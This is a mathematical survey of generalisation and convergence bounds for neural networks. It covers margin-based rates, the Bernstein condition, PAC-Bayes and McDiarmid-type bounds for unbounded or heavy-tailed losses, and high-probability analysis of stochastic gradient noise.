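Ji and Telgarsky noted that this would improve their bound for full gradient descent, but only to 1/(γ⁴n), because they measured the class by how far each neuron moves. That distance is of order 1/(γ²√m). If all m neurons moved that far in the worst directions, the total distance would be of order 1/γ², but it is actually only of order 1/γ. Arora and colleagues' argument uses the total distance, but the error it adds for neurons that switch on or off is then of order 1/(γ⁴√m), so the width would have to grow with n.

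Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks*, combine the two measures. For the few neurons that may switch, they bound the complexity using the distance each neuron moves. The other neurons behave almost linearly, so the total distance is enough for them. This reduces the complexity to order 1/(γ√n) and the test loss to order 1/(γ²n), still at polylogarithmic width. No better dependence on γ and n is possible, up to logarithmic factors.

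### The Bernstein condition

Zero training error makes the fast rate look like a reward for perfect fitting, but the actual requirement is weaker. Let R(w) be the test loss of a model w, R* the best achievable value and u a model that attains it. The loss satisfies the Bernstein condition with constant B if

Var(ℓ(w, Z) − ℓ(u, Z)) ≤ B (R(w) − R*)

for every model w, where Z is a new example. Applied to the difference of the two losses, Bernstein's inequality then bounds the excess risk by a quantity of order (M + B) log(1/δ)/n, by the same rearrangement as above.

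The Bernstein condition bounds the variance of the excess loss by a constant B times its mean. It is distinct from Bernstein's inequality, which is a theorem about sums of independent variables, and from the moment condition in Duchi's lectures, which restricts the tails of a single variable. The condition can fail even when the losses are bounded. Suppose every label is +1 with probability 1/2 + ε, and the only models are "always +1" and "always −1". The difference of their losses has mean 2ε and variance close to 1, so no fixed B works as ε tends to zero. Telling which model is better takes about 1/ε² examples, whichever inequality is used.

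In several standard settings the condition does hold.

- If the best loss is zero and losses are at most M, then B = M. The separable data above are of this kind.
- For squared loss with labels and predictions between −1 and 1, B = 16, however noisy the labels are, as long as u is the best function of all.
- If every label of an otherwise perfect rule flips with probability q < 1/2, the 0–1 loss satisfies it with B = 1/(1 − 2q). At q = 0.45 that is 10, and at q = 1/2 the condition fails.

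### Deep networks, and Bernstein's inequality for activation patterns

For deep networks the margin condition is the same, with all layers moving: some set of weight changes with total squared length 1 must raise every y·f(x) on the training set at a rate of at least γ. Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent on a deep ReLU network then has an average test loss along its path of order

L⁶ log²T/(γ²n),

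again up to further logarithms. Their table of results lists a width of L¹⁶/γ⁸, but that width covers only the training error. The theorem on test loss requires n³d times as much. It also uses the symmetric initialisation from the regression theorem, under which the gradients of all lower layers are zero at the start. So γ is in effect the margin of the last hidden layer alone.

Bernstein's inequality appears at two points in their control of the on/off patterns. One is the count of switching neurons. In layer k, a neuron that switches for the input x either started within a distance τ of its switching point, or its input changed by more than τ. Given the lower layers, the neurons that start close to the switching point are independent rare events, with probability and variance of order τ. Bernstein's inequality keeps their number below order mτ except with probability exp(−cmτ). The other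 neurons cannot be numerous, because each contributes more than τ² to a total squared change that is at most of order L⁴S² log m, where S bounds how far any layer's weights move. Balancing the two counts gives

L^(4/3) (log m)^(1/3) (mS)^(2/3)

switches per layer, with the power 2/3 that Allen-Zhu and colleagues also found.

Hoeffding's inequality would give exp(−2mτ²) for the same count. Either bound is enough on the training inputs, but the proof also has to bound the network's output at every input on the sphere, which requires a union bound over a net. For m = 10¹², τ = m^(−1/3) = 0.0001 and inputs with d = 3,072 coordinates, as in CIFAR, the logarithm of the number of net points is at least 44,000. Hoeffding's exponent is 20,000, which is too small for the union bound, and Bernstein's is about 44 million.

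The second use concerns the neurons that have switched. Their number s is small, but nobody knows in advance which ones they are, so the proof must bound the signal through every possible set of s neurons. That signal's squared length is a sum of s squared Gaussians, each divided by m/2. Bernstein's inequality for sub-exponential variables shows that it exceeds its mean by more than 1/L² with probability at most

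2exp(−c · min(m²/(sL⁴), m/L²)).

Since s is at most of order m/(L² log m), the second entry is smaller, so the exponential part of the tail determines the bound, as it rarely did in the two-layer proofs. The bound is still strong enough for a union bound over all sets of s neurons. Earlier proofs also took a net of vectors for each set, a step that Li and colleagues avoid.

Most of the depth factor comes instead from the largest loss that any network in the class can have at any input, which appears in the fast-rate lemma. Earlier proofs bounded this loss by following the worst case through every layer, which gives Cᴸ. Li and colleagues apply their bounds on a net of spacing 1/(Cᴸ√m), so that Cᴸ enters only through its logarithm, and the output changes by at most order L² per unit of movement. They then use the smoothness of the logistic loss to convert this into a bound on the loss, which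 squares the L². Using the fact that the logistic loss never changes faster than its argument would seem to cut the factor L⁶ to L³ or less.

For deep networks with smooth activations, Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2025) had already proved a bound of e^(O(L))/(γ²n), at a width of 1/γ^(6L+4). If the constant in the exponent is 1, eᴸ is smaller than L⁶ for depths from 2 to 16. An older bound for deep ReLU networks, by Chen and colleagues (2021), shrinks more slowly with n. It is L^(3/2)/(γ√n) plus a term that vanishes as the width grows. Ignoring that term, it is smaller than the L⁶ bound until n exceeds about L⁹/γ², which is about two million examples for three layers and γ = 0.1.

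### Algorithmic stability

A different route to 1/n avoids classes of functions altogether. A learning algorithm is uniformly β-stable if replacing one training example changes the trained model's loss at any point by at most β. The expected generalisation gap is then at most β, but for a long time the bounds that hold with high probability were worse, at first by a factor of √n and later by log n. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, removed the last logarithm. For losses between 0 and M the gap is at most of order

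β log(1/δ) + √(v log(1/δ)/n) + M log(1/δ)/n,

where v is the variance of the trained model's loss on a new example. This v is at most M times the test loss, so if β and the test loss are both of order 1/n, so is the whole bound. The proof splits the gap into a sum of independent terms, which Bernstein's inequality covers, and a sum of dependent ones. The p-th moment of the dependent part, after taking the p-th root, grows in proportion to p, which by the table of equivalent descriptions makes it sub-exponential. The result holds in any Hilbert space (a vector space with an inner product, possibly of infinite dimension), so it applies to gradients as well as losses, with no dependence on the number of weights.

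To use this, one has to prove that training is stable, by comparing gradient descent on two data sets that differ in one example. If the loss is convex, the shared examples never drive the two runs apart. Otherwise each step of size η can multiply their distance by 1 + cη, and over many steps these factors compound to exp(cΣη). Proofs limit this growth by letting the step size fall like 1/t, which makes training too slow in practice. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this to 1/√t for certain networks in which scaling all weights only rescales the output, because only the direction of the weights then matters for classification. For very wide networks with smooth activations, the loss is nearly convex, and a stability argument gave the rate 1/(γ²n) before Lei and colleagues proved it for ReLU. The earlier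 argument relies on second derivatives, which ReLU lacks.

### The bounds in numbers

The table gives the margin bounds at γ = 0.1 and n = 50,000, with L = 3 for the deep networks and all constants and logarithms set to 1. A bound above 0.5 does not guarantee better accuracy than random guessing.

| Result | Network | Test error | Value | Width | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky | ReLU, shallow | 1/(γ²√n) | 0.45 | 1/γ⁸ | 10⁸ |
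| Lei and colleagues | ReLU, shallow | 1/(γ²n) | 0.002 | 1/γ⁸ | 10⁸ |
| Chen and colleagues | ReLU, deep | L^(3/2)/(γ√n), if much wider | 0.23 | L²²/γ⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Taheri and colleagues | Smooth, deep | eᴸ/(γ²n) | 0.04 | 1/γ^(6L+4) | 10²² |
| Li and colleagues | ReLU, deep | L⁶/(γ²n) | 1.5 | n³dL¹⁶/γ⁸ | 5 × 10²⁹ · d |

The bounds are much worse once constants and logarithmic factors are included. Ji and Telgarsky's theorem is the only one of the five with explicit constants. With ε = δ = 0.01, it requires 9 × 10¹⁴ neurons and 44 million steps, and the resulting bound on the test error is 84. The bound drops below 0.5 only at about two billion examples. In Li and colleagues' bound, the factor log²T alone raises 1.5 to about 215. The shallow fast rate also gets worse, because the lemma behind it multiplies 𝓡² by (log n)³/4, which is 317 at this sample size. This raises 0.002 to 0.6 before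 any other constant is included.

The rate may still be right. Li and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks of width 128 on the noisy XOR data for 500 steps, varying n at d = 6 and then d at n = 64. The test loss was about 0.15d²/n in both series. Since the margin is of order 1/d, this matches the predicted 1/(γ²n) scaling, although the proven margin of 1/(60d) gives 3,600d²/n, which is 24,000 times larger. The experiment was small. At d = 6 the whole distribution has 64 points, and a random sample of 64 examples contains nearly two thirds of them.

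## Losses and labels without an upper limit

McDiarmid's inequality supplied the confidence term in the Rademacher bound on classification error. Let F be a function of n independent examples, and suppose that replacing the k-th example while keeping the others fixed never changes F by more than cₖ. Then

P(F − E F ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t²/Σₖ cₖ²).

In a test-error proof, F is the largest gap between test loss and training loss over a class of networks. If the loss lies between 0 and M, replacing one of the n training examples changes F by at most M/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, F then exceeds its mean by more than M√(log(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ. If the loss has no upper limit, this argument gives no bound.

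Many common losses have no upper limit. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) gives the squared and absolute losses for regression and cross-entropy for classification as examples. Squared error is unbounded even for a bounded predictor if the labels contain Gaussian noise. Cross-entropy is unbounded because the network's outputs can be arbitrarily large.

### Squared error with Gaussian noise

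Suppose the labels have ψ₂ norm K and the predictions f(x) never exceed B in absolute value. By the triangle inequality, y − f(x) has ψ₂ norm at most K + B/√(log 2). Squaring a variable squares its norm, so

‖(y − f(x))²‖ψ₁ ≤ (K + B/√(log 2))².

Squared error with sub-Gaussian labels is therefore sub-exponential.

For Gaussian noise the norm can be computed exactly. Let y = f*(x) + Z, where f* is the target and Z a standard Gaussian, and let a = f*(x) − f(x) be the predictor's error before noise. The loss is (Z + a)², and for s < 1/2

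E exp(s(Z + a)²) = exp(a²s/(1 − 2s))/√(1 − 2s).

The ψ₁ norm is 1/s at the value of s where this expression equals 2.

| Error a | Mean loss | Standard deviation | ψ₁ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 101 | 20 | 148 |

If the target and prediction both lie between −1 and 1, a is at most 2 and the tail parameter is at most 9.0. The triangle inequality gives a looser bound of 16.3. For large a, the tail parameter grows like a²/log 2.

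### McDiarmid's inequality for sub-exponential differences

Kontorovich (2013), in *Concentration in unbounded metric spaces and algorithmic stability*, replaced the fixed limits cₖ with a sub-Gaussian condition. Maurer and Pontil (2021), in *Some Hoeffding- and Bernstein-type Concentration Inequalities*, extended this approach to sub-exponential differences. Fix all examples except the k-th, and let Fₖ be F minus its average over the k-th example. Let K be the largest ψ₁ norm that any Fₖ can have, whatever the other examples are, and V the largest possible value of Σₖ ‖Fₖ‖²ψ₁. Then

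P(F − E F > t) ≤ exp(−t²/(4e²V + 2eKt)).

Here the ψ₁ norm is the smallest K that satisfies the moment condition for sub-exponential variables. The tail has the same two regimes as in Bernstein's inequality, which is the special case where F is a sum.

Chernoff's method uses the moment generating function of F, which does not factorise when F is not a sum. Maurer and Pontil instead use the entropy method, which expresses log E exp(s(F − E F)) as s times the integral of D(r)/r² from 0 to s. Here D(r) is the relative entropy (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the data distribution reweighted by exp(rF) and the original one. D(r) is at most an average of the sum of the relative entropies for one example at a time, so only calculations with a single random variable remain.

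In a Rademacher argument, the new inequality replaces the bounded-loss inequality in the step that controls F − E F. The other step, which bounds E F by twice the Rademacher complexity, does not require a bounded loss. For squared error, it requires little more than a finite second moment of the labels, because the terms yᵢ² are the same for every network and cancel out of the complexity.

In the example with errors of at most 2, every predictor's loss is at most (|Z| + 2)², so replacing one example changes F by at most 1/n times the larger of two such terms. K is then at most 16.4/n and V at most 16.4²/n in Maurer and Pontil's norm. For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, F exceeds its mean by at most 0.86. This bound is large for a problem whose best achievable loss is 1, but it shrinks like 1/√n.

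Maurer and Pontil also state a version for losses whose values at any two data points differ by at most L times the distance between the points. It adds the term 16eL‖‖X‖‖ψ₁√(log(1/δ)/n), where ‖X‖ is the length of a random data point. This covers absolute error in linear regression with sub-exponential inputs and labels. Squared error has no such constant L with unbounded labels, because its slope grows with the error.

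### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a random predictor drawn from a distribution ρ, which may depend on the training data in any way. The bound is looser the further ρ is from a distribution π chosen before the data are seen. The distribution ρ is called the posterior and π the prior, although they need not be related by Bayes' rule.

Let R(w) be the test loss of predictor w and R̂(w) its training loss. The tail assumption is that some function ψ satisfies

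log E exp(λ(R(w) − ℓ(w, Z))) ≤ ψ(λ)

for every predictor w and every λ in an interval (0, b). The left-hand side is the cumulant generating function, the logarithm of the moment generating function. Casado, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *PAC-Bayes-Chernoff bounds for unbounded losses*, take as their starting point a theorem of Banerjee and Montúfar. For any fixed λ in that interval, with probability at least 1 − δ, every ρ satisfies

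E_ρ R(w) ≤ E_ρ R̂(w) + (KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ))/(λn) + ψ(λ)/λ.

- E_ρ R̂(w) is the average training loss of predictors drawn from ρ.
- KL(ρ‖π) is the relative entropy between posterior and prior. If both are Gaussian with standard deviation s, centred at the trained weights and the initial weights, it equals the squared distance between those weights divided by 2s².
- log(1/δ) is the price of confidence.
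- ψ(λ)/λ is the price of the loss's tails. It grows with λ, while the preceding term shrinks.

The proof starts with exp(λn(R(w) − R̂(w)) − nψ(λ)), which has mean at most 1 for every w because the examples are independent. Its average over π therefore also has mean at most 1, so by Markov's inequality that average is below 1/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality, E_ρ g ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + log E_π exp(g), then turns this into a bound that holds for every ρ simultaneously.

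The best λ depends on KL(ρ‖π), and hence on the data, but the theorem requires choosing it beforehand. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, divide the possible outcomes into n groups according to the size of KL(ρ‖π), choose the best λ within each, and apply a union bound. If ψ(λ) = σ²λ²/2 and KL(ρ‖π) ≤ n, the resulting gap is at most

√(2σ²(KL(ρ‖π) + log(en/δ))/n).

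For σ² = 18, n = 50,000, δ = 0.01 and a relative entropy of 500, the bound is 0.61, of which the union bound contributes only 0.007. For sub-exponential tails, a term proportional to 1/n is added to the square root. Casado and colleagues instead optimise λ exactly, which also adds a log n term. They measure each predictor's gap by its own Chernoff exponent, which has a tail no heavier than an exponential variable's, whatever the tails of the loss.

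The value σ² = 18 comes from the regression example. The definition of ψ involves R(w) − ℓ(w, Z), so it constrains only how far the loss can fall below its mean. For (Z + a)², the function ψ(λ) = (1 + 2a²)λ² works for every λ > 0, which gives σ² = 18 at a = 2. The squared error has a Gaussian lower tail, and its exponential upper tail does not affect ψ. Any non-negative loss with a finite second moment also has a Gaussian lower tail. Since exp(−u) ≤ 1 − u + u²/2 for u ≥ 0, one can take ψ(λ) = λ² E ℓ²/2. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) uses this, with the largest second moment over all predictors.

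The upper tail matters again when a proof compares the trained predictor with the best one, because the proof must then show that the best predictor's training loss is not far above its test loss. Proofs of faster rates rely on this comparison. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that the faster rates for bounded losses under a Bernstein-type condition extend to losses with sub-exponential tails.

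### Multiplicative noise

Radar and ultrasound images contain speckle, a grainy interference pattern that multiplies the signal instead of adding to it. Jana (2026), in *Minimax Theory of Likelihood-Based Deep Learning for Speckle Regression*, models it as

yᵢ = f*(xᵢ)ξᵢ + ζᵢ,

where ξᵢ is standard Gaussian and ζᵢ is Gaussian with known variance σ². The mean of yᵢ is zero whatever f* is, so least squares would learn the zero function. The squared labels do carry the signal, since yᵢ² has mean f*(xᵢ)² + σ². They are multiples of squared Gaussians, with ψ₁ norm (8/3)(f*(xᵢ)² + σ²).

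The estimator is the ReLU network that minimises the negative log-likelihood

(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ²/(f(xᵢ)² + σ²) + log(f(xᵢ)² + σ²)].

The proof treats the case σ = 0, because f*² + σ² is as smooth as f*². Let vᵢ = f*(xᵢ)²/f(xᵢ)². The expected loss of f exceeds that of f* by the average of vᵢ − 1 − log vᵢ. If f and f* stay between two positive constants, this is at least a constant times r², the average of (vᵢ − 1)², and r² is of the same order as the mean squared error of f. The random part of the loss difference is

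(1/n) Σᵢ (vᵢ − 1)(ξᵢ² − 1),

a weighted sum of centred squared Gaussians. For one fixed f, it is at most of order r√(s/n) + s/n with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−s). Jana obtains this from the Hanson–Wright inequality for a diagonal matrix, which is Bernstein's inequality for a weighted sum of squares.

A network of width N and fixed depth has about N² weights, so a union bound over a fine net of networks requires s of order N² log n. Such a network can approximate f* with an error of order N^(−2γ), where γ is, in the simplest case, the number of derivatives of f* divided by the input dimension. Together,

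r² is at most of order r√(N² log n/n) + N² log n/n + N^(−4γ),

so r² is at most of order N² log n/n + N^(−4γ). The two terms balance at N = (n/log n)^(1/(4γ+2)), which gives the rate

(log n/n)^(2γ/(2γ+1)).

The factor r in front of the root is essential, and it appears because the variance of the loss difference is at most a constant times its mean, so the Bernstein condition holds although the loss is unbounded. Jana also proves a lower bound that matches this rate up to logarithms. The rate is the same as for additive Gaussian noise, so multiplying the signal by noise does not worsen it. The paper invokes Bernstein's inequality by name only for a smaller step, to show that the average squared label stays below a constant except with probability exp(−cn). This bounds the error from replacing the estimator by the nearest network in the net.

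The theorem assumes that the likelihood estimator is an exact minimiser over all networks in the class, and the proof does not show that gradient descent finds one. The experiments used Adam, a standard variant of stochastic gradient descent, on networks of width 50. With 4,000 examples, the test error was lowest after about 10 to 20 passes through the data and then rose slightly, so lowering the negative log-likelihood further made the predictions worse. Even the shallowest of these networks, with five hidden layers, had more than 10,000 weights, over twice the number of examples. With γ = 1 and constants set to 1, the width given by the theorem at this sample size is about 3.

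### One tail parameter for every predictor

Jana clips every network's output to lie between 1/M and M. Without the lower limit, the proof would fail when σ = 0, because the term yᵢ²/f(xᵢ)² has ψ₁ norm 8vᵢ/3, which has no upper bound when f can approach zero. Clipping makes one tail parameter valid for every network that could be the minimiser, but it also puts a factor of 1/M⁸ in the lower bound on the expected loss difference. This factor is about 10⁻³² for the M = 9,999 used in the experiments.

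Ordinary training does not clip the network's output. For the two-layer network with fixed output signs and inputs of length 1, the output at any input changes by at most the distance the weights travel. By the argument used for regression above, that distance is at most of order √τ after training time τ, so the error a can be as large as order √τ and the ψ₁ norm of the squared error can grow like τ. When the target just lies in the kernel's function space and the capacity condition imposes no restriction, the best training time is √n. The tail parameter can then be of order √n, which cancels the usual 1/√n factor, so the bound does not shrink as n grows. Trained networks probably never come near this worst case, but a proof has to exclude it by other means, as the comparison with kernel gradient descent does.

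Cross-entropy has the same problem more severely. If the network separates the training data, the training loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. Doubling the outputs lowers the training loss but roughly doubles the loss on any new example that the network gets badly wrong. No finite tail parameter covers all the networks that ever longer training would produce.

Casado and colleagues compared InceptionV3-type networks on CIFAR-10 and showed how much predictors with the same architecture differ.

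| Network | Test accuracy | Weight norm | Variance of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.3% | 304 | 3.58 |
| With a penalty on the weights | 86.6% | 200 | 2.21 |
| Trained on random labels | 10.1% | 311 | 12.6 |
| All weights zero | 10.0% | 0 | 0 |

A uniform ψ has to cover the network trained on random labels, so in the Gaussian regime the bound for the ordinary network is at least 1.9 times as large as one based on its own variance. Weight norms alone would not reveal this, because the two networks' norms differ by 2 per cent and their variances by a factor of 3.5.

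Some PAC-Bayes theorems replace the uniform assumption with a weaker one about an average over the prior, but this may not help. Suppose a predictor has a single weight w and predicts wx, every label is 0, and x² is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The test loss R(w) is w². With probability 2⁻ⁿ every training input is 0 and the training loss R̂(w) is zero, so E exp(λn(R(w) − R̂(w))) is at least 2⁻ⁿ exp(λnw²). The average of this expectation over a standard Gaussian prior is infinite when λn ≥ 1/2. For every smaller λ, the complexity term exceeds 2(KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ)), regardless of the number of examples.

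Casado and colleagues let ψ depend on the predictor. Every step of the proof above still holds if one subtracts nψ(w, λ) instead of nψ(λ), and the bound then contains the posterior average E_ρ ψ(w, λ). In the one-weight example, one can take ψ(w, λ) = λ²w⁴. Its posterior average is finite for any Gaussian ρ, and the bound shrinks like 1/√n again. Predictors that training never returns no longer affect the bound, but one still has to know ψ(w, λ) for the predictors that it does return, and this depends on the unknown data distribution.

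*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) estimates the sub-Gaussian constant from the losses of one trained model on validation data. This is a useful diagnostic, but it does not establish the sub-Gaussian assumption. Any finite sample has a finite moment generating function, even if the true loss distribution has none, and a constant fitted to one model does not cover the others in the prior's range.

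### When only a few moments exist

Heavier-tailed labels may have only a few finite moments, and then the moment generating function of the squared error is infinite for every s > 0. A bound on the test loss from above still survives. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, prove it for non-negative losses whose p-th moment, for some p between 1 and 2, is at most M_p for every predictor in the class. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor's test loss is at most its training loss plus twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses plus

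M_p^(1/p) · ((p/(p − 1)) · log(1/δ)/n)^((p−1)/p).

A non-negative loss can lower the gap F by any amount but raise it only by a limited amount. Let h be the predictor with the largest gap after the k-th example's loss is removed from the training average. Putting the example back lowers F by at most the loss of h on that example, divided by n. Since h does not depend on the k-th example, the p-th moment of this decrease is at most M_p/nᵖ. The proof uses the largest p-th moment of any single predictor's loss, whereas the sub-exponential version needed a tail bound for the largest loss among all predictors.

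In the regression example with errors of at most 2, M₂ is 43, and for n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01 the extra term is 0.089, compared with 0.86 from the sub-exponential inequality. The weaker assumption gives the better bound here because the inequality is one-sided. Convergence is slower when fewer moments are bounded. With M_p = 1 and the same n and δ, the term is 0.014 for p = 2, 0.065 for p = 1.5 and 0.53 for p = 1.1.

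The bound in the other direction loses its logarithmic dependence on 1/δ, because a single extreme label can push the training loss far above the test loss, and the probability of this falls only like a power of the deviation. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (2024) points out that some PAC-Bayes bounds under moment assumptions contain a term proportional to 1/δ instead of log(1/δ). At δ = 10⁻⁶, 1/δ is a million and log(1/δ) is about 14.

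This affects guarantees on the excess risk, which need the best predictor's training loss to be close to its test loss. That predictor is fixed in advance, so no union bound is needed. If its loss has variance v, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the deviation by √(v/(nδ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. Replacing the average with a median of averages over separate blocks of data improves the 1/δ in this bound to log(1/δ), up to a constant factor, but training must then minimise this median instead of the usual loss.

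## Stochastic gradients: how heavy their tails may be

Labels without an upper limit also affect training, because the gradient of the squared loss grows in proportion to the error. Most of the convergence proofs so far used the full gradient, an average over all n examples. In practice, training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the gradient on one random example or a small random batch. Write F(w) for the training loss and gₜ for the gradient that SGD computes at step t. The gradient noise is

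eₜ = gₜ − ∇F(wₜ).

A run can contain millions of such errors, and a proof has to show that they largely cancel. One way around this is to take steps so small that SGD stays close to gradient flow, as Polaczyk and Cyranka do. They report that no explicit step size for ReLU networks is better than order 1/n², which is 10⁻¹² for a million examples.

### Errors that depend on the past

The errors are not independent, because the size of eₜ depends on the current weights, which depend on the examples SGD drew earlier. But if every example is equally likely at each step, eₜ has mean zero given everything before step t. The errors are therefore martingale differences, and their running total is a martingale, like the sum of log-lengths across layers in a deep network.

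Chernoff's method needs no more than this. Let Y₁, …, Y_T be real-valued martingale differences with sum S_T, and suppose that, whatever the past,

E[exp(sYₜ) | past] ≤ exp(s²τ²/2) for |s| ≤ 1/b.

Averaging over the last term first, with the past held fixed, gives

E exp(sS_T) = E[exp(sS_{T−1}) · E[exp(sY_T) | past]] ≤ exp(s²τ²/2) · E exp(sS_{T−1}).

Repeating this T times gives exp(Ts²τ²/2), the same bound as for independent terms. The rest of the proof of Bernstein's inequality goes through unchanged, and

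P(|S_T| > t) ≤ 2exp(−½ min(t²/(Tτ²), t/b)).

This is the conditional Bernstein inequality. Once T is at least 2(b/τ)² log(2/δ), the accumulated noise is at most

τ√(2T log(2/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. With τ = b = 1, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, that is 326, whereas errors that all had the same sign could add up to about 10,000. Lowering δ to one in a million raises the bound only to 539.

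A version that David Freedman proved in 1975 lets the noise level itself be random. Suppose no Yₜ exceeds B, and let V_T be the sum of the conditional variances E[Yₜ² | past]. Then

P(S_T ≥ t and V_T ≤ v for some T) ≤ exp(−(t²/2)/(v + Bt/3)).

The random variance matters because gradient noise often shrinks as the fit improves, and a proof that assumes the worst noise level at every step ignores this decrease. Ji and Telgarsky's one-pass bound on test error relied on an inequality of this type.

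### Training on one example at a time

In *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) used the conditional Bernstein inequality to follow a two-layer ReLU network far from its starting point. The inputs are Gaussian and the target is the linear function β(θ⋆·x), where θ⋆ is a unit vector. Starting from very small weights, SGD draws one example per step, with replacement, from a fixed training set and updates both layers at a constant learning rate.

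The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the root-mean-square error on new inputs falls to order βε and every neuron's weight vector ends up within an angle of order ε log(1/ε) of either θ⋆ or −θ⋆. Up to logarithms, it requires (d + log(1/δ))/ε² training examples and D²/ε³ steps, where D = d + log(16m/(δε)). The width m enters only through the logarithm in D.

The gradient on one example may be nowhere near the average gradient. The proof therefore groups the steps into blocks of K and compares the total movement over a block with a single step along the average gradient. In units where the average gradient has size of order 1, the noise in one step is at most of order D and has variance of order D, because every training input has squared length at most of order D. The inequality must hold for all neurons, all blocks and a net of 5ᵈ directions at once, which takes a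 failure probability of exp(−cD) for each event, where c is a constant. The accumulated noise over a block is then at most of order

√(K · D · D) + D · D = D√K + D².

The systematic part of the movement grows in proportion to K, so the relative error is of order D/√K + D²/K. The proof requires this error to be about ε/log(1/ε), so K must be of order D² log²(1/ε)/ε². The weights must also barely move within a block, which limits the learning rate to order ε³/(D² log³(1/ε)) in the paper's normalised units.

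The martingale argument covers only the random choice of examples. The training set also differs from the true distribution, and this error doesn't cancel over time because SGD keeps reusing the same examples. Tsikouras and colleagues bound this error separately, for all activation patterns at once. The noise bounds hold only while the weights stay in a certain region, so the proof multiplies each noise term by an indicator that drops to 0 when the weights first leave it. The indicator's value at step t is known before SGD draws the next example, so the terms remain martingale differences. The proof then shows that the weights never leave the region.

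In an experiment with d = 2, 1,000 neurons and 2,000 examples, the loss fell below 10⁻⁶ after 6,440 steps at a normalised learning rate of 0.003. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and constants set to 1, the theorem requires a learning rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 10 million steps. The setting also favours SGD, because the labels are noise-free and so the gradient noise vanishes at an exact fit.

### Noise with heavier tails

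Other theorems assume a tail for the noise and allow any smooth loss. For a ReLU network with fixed weights and squared loss, the gradient on one example is the error f(x) − y times a factor that grows at most linearly with the input. If the inputs and labels are sub-Gaussian, both factors are sub-Gaussian, so the gradient is sub-exponential. *Sub-Weibull distributions* (Vladimirova, Girard and colleagues, 2019) proves the general rule that tail parameters θ add when variables are multiplied, where θ = 1/2 is sub-Gaussian and θ = 1 is sub-exponential. If the label noise is sub-exponential, the gradient has θ = 1 + 1/2 = 3/2, and its moment generating function may be infinite for every s > 0.

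Madden, Dall'Anese and Becker (2024), in *High Probability Convergence Bounds for Non-convex Stochastic Gradient Descent with Sub-Weibull Noise*, cover such tails. They assume that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most Λ per unit of movement. Expanding the loss around wₜ and adding up the steps gives, for step sizes ηₜ ≤ 1/Λ,

½ Σ ηₜ‖∇F(wₜ)‖² ≤ F(w₀) − F* − Σ ηₜ(1 − Ληₜ)⟨∇F(wₜ), eₜ⟩ + (Λ/2) Σ ηₜ²‖eₜ‖²,

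where F* is the smallest possible loss. If the right-hand side stays bounded while the step sizes add up to a large number, the gradient must have been small at some step. This is convergence to a near-stationary point.

The first noise sum is a martingale whose terms have scales proportional to ηₜ‖∇F(wₜ)‖. The terms can be large only where the gradient is large, which is also where SGD makes fast progress. A Freedman-type inequality bounds this sum by a small fraction of Σ ηₜ‖∇F(wₜ)‖² plus a term proportional to log(1/δ). The first part of the bound moves to the left-hand side.

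For θ > 1 the proof has to truncate. If the noise has scale K, each term stays below K log(T/δ)^θ with probability at least 1 − 2δ/T, so all T terms do with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Below that level,

(x/K)^(1/θ) ≥ x/(K log(T/δ)^(θ−1)),

so the truncated terms behave like sub-exponential ones with a scale larger by a factor of log(T/δ)^(θ−1). For T = 10⁶, δ = 10⁻⁶ and θ = 2 the factor is 28.

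With step sizes c/√(t+1), the weighted average of the squared gradient norms after T steps is at most of order

[log T · log(1/δ)^(2θ) + log(T/δ)^(max(0, θ−1)) · log(1/δ)] / √T.

(The journal prints a minimum in the second exponent, but the theorem's formula for θ > 1 requires a maximum.) The 1/√T rate is the same for every θ, and only the logarithmic factors get worse as θ grows. An earlier version, *High-probability Convergence Bounds for Non-convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020), lets the constant c depend on δ and θ, which reduces the first term to √(log T) · log(1/δ)^θ. The table shows both bounds for a million steps and δ = 10⁻⁶, with all constants set to 1.

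| Noise | θ | Bound, fixed c | Bound, c adapted to δ and θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian | 1/2 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Sub-exponential | 1 | 2.7 | 0.07 |
| Heavier | 2 | 504 | 1.1 |

The true constants also grow with θ. The theorem contains the factor (4eθ)^(2θ), which is 118 for θ = 1 and about 224,000 for θ = 2.

The proof probably causes part of this growth. Madden and colleagues bound the sum of the squared errors ‖eₜ‖², each weighted by the squared step size, with an inequality that allows all the errors to be large at once. With a constant step size c/√T, this sum is c² times the average of T squared errors, and a martingale inequality would show that the average is close to its mean. For long runs, the heavy tail should then affect only terms that shrink like 1/T, up to logarithms.

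For θ > 1/2, the theorem also requires a bounded gradient. Li and Liu (2022), in *High Probability Guarantees for Nonconvex Stochastic Gradient Descent with Heavy Tails*, require only that the step size times the gradient be bounded, and they bound both the training error and the test error.

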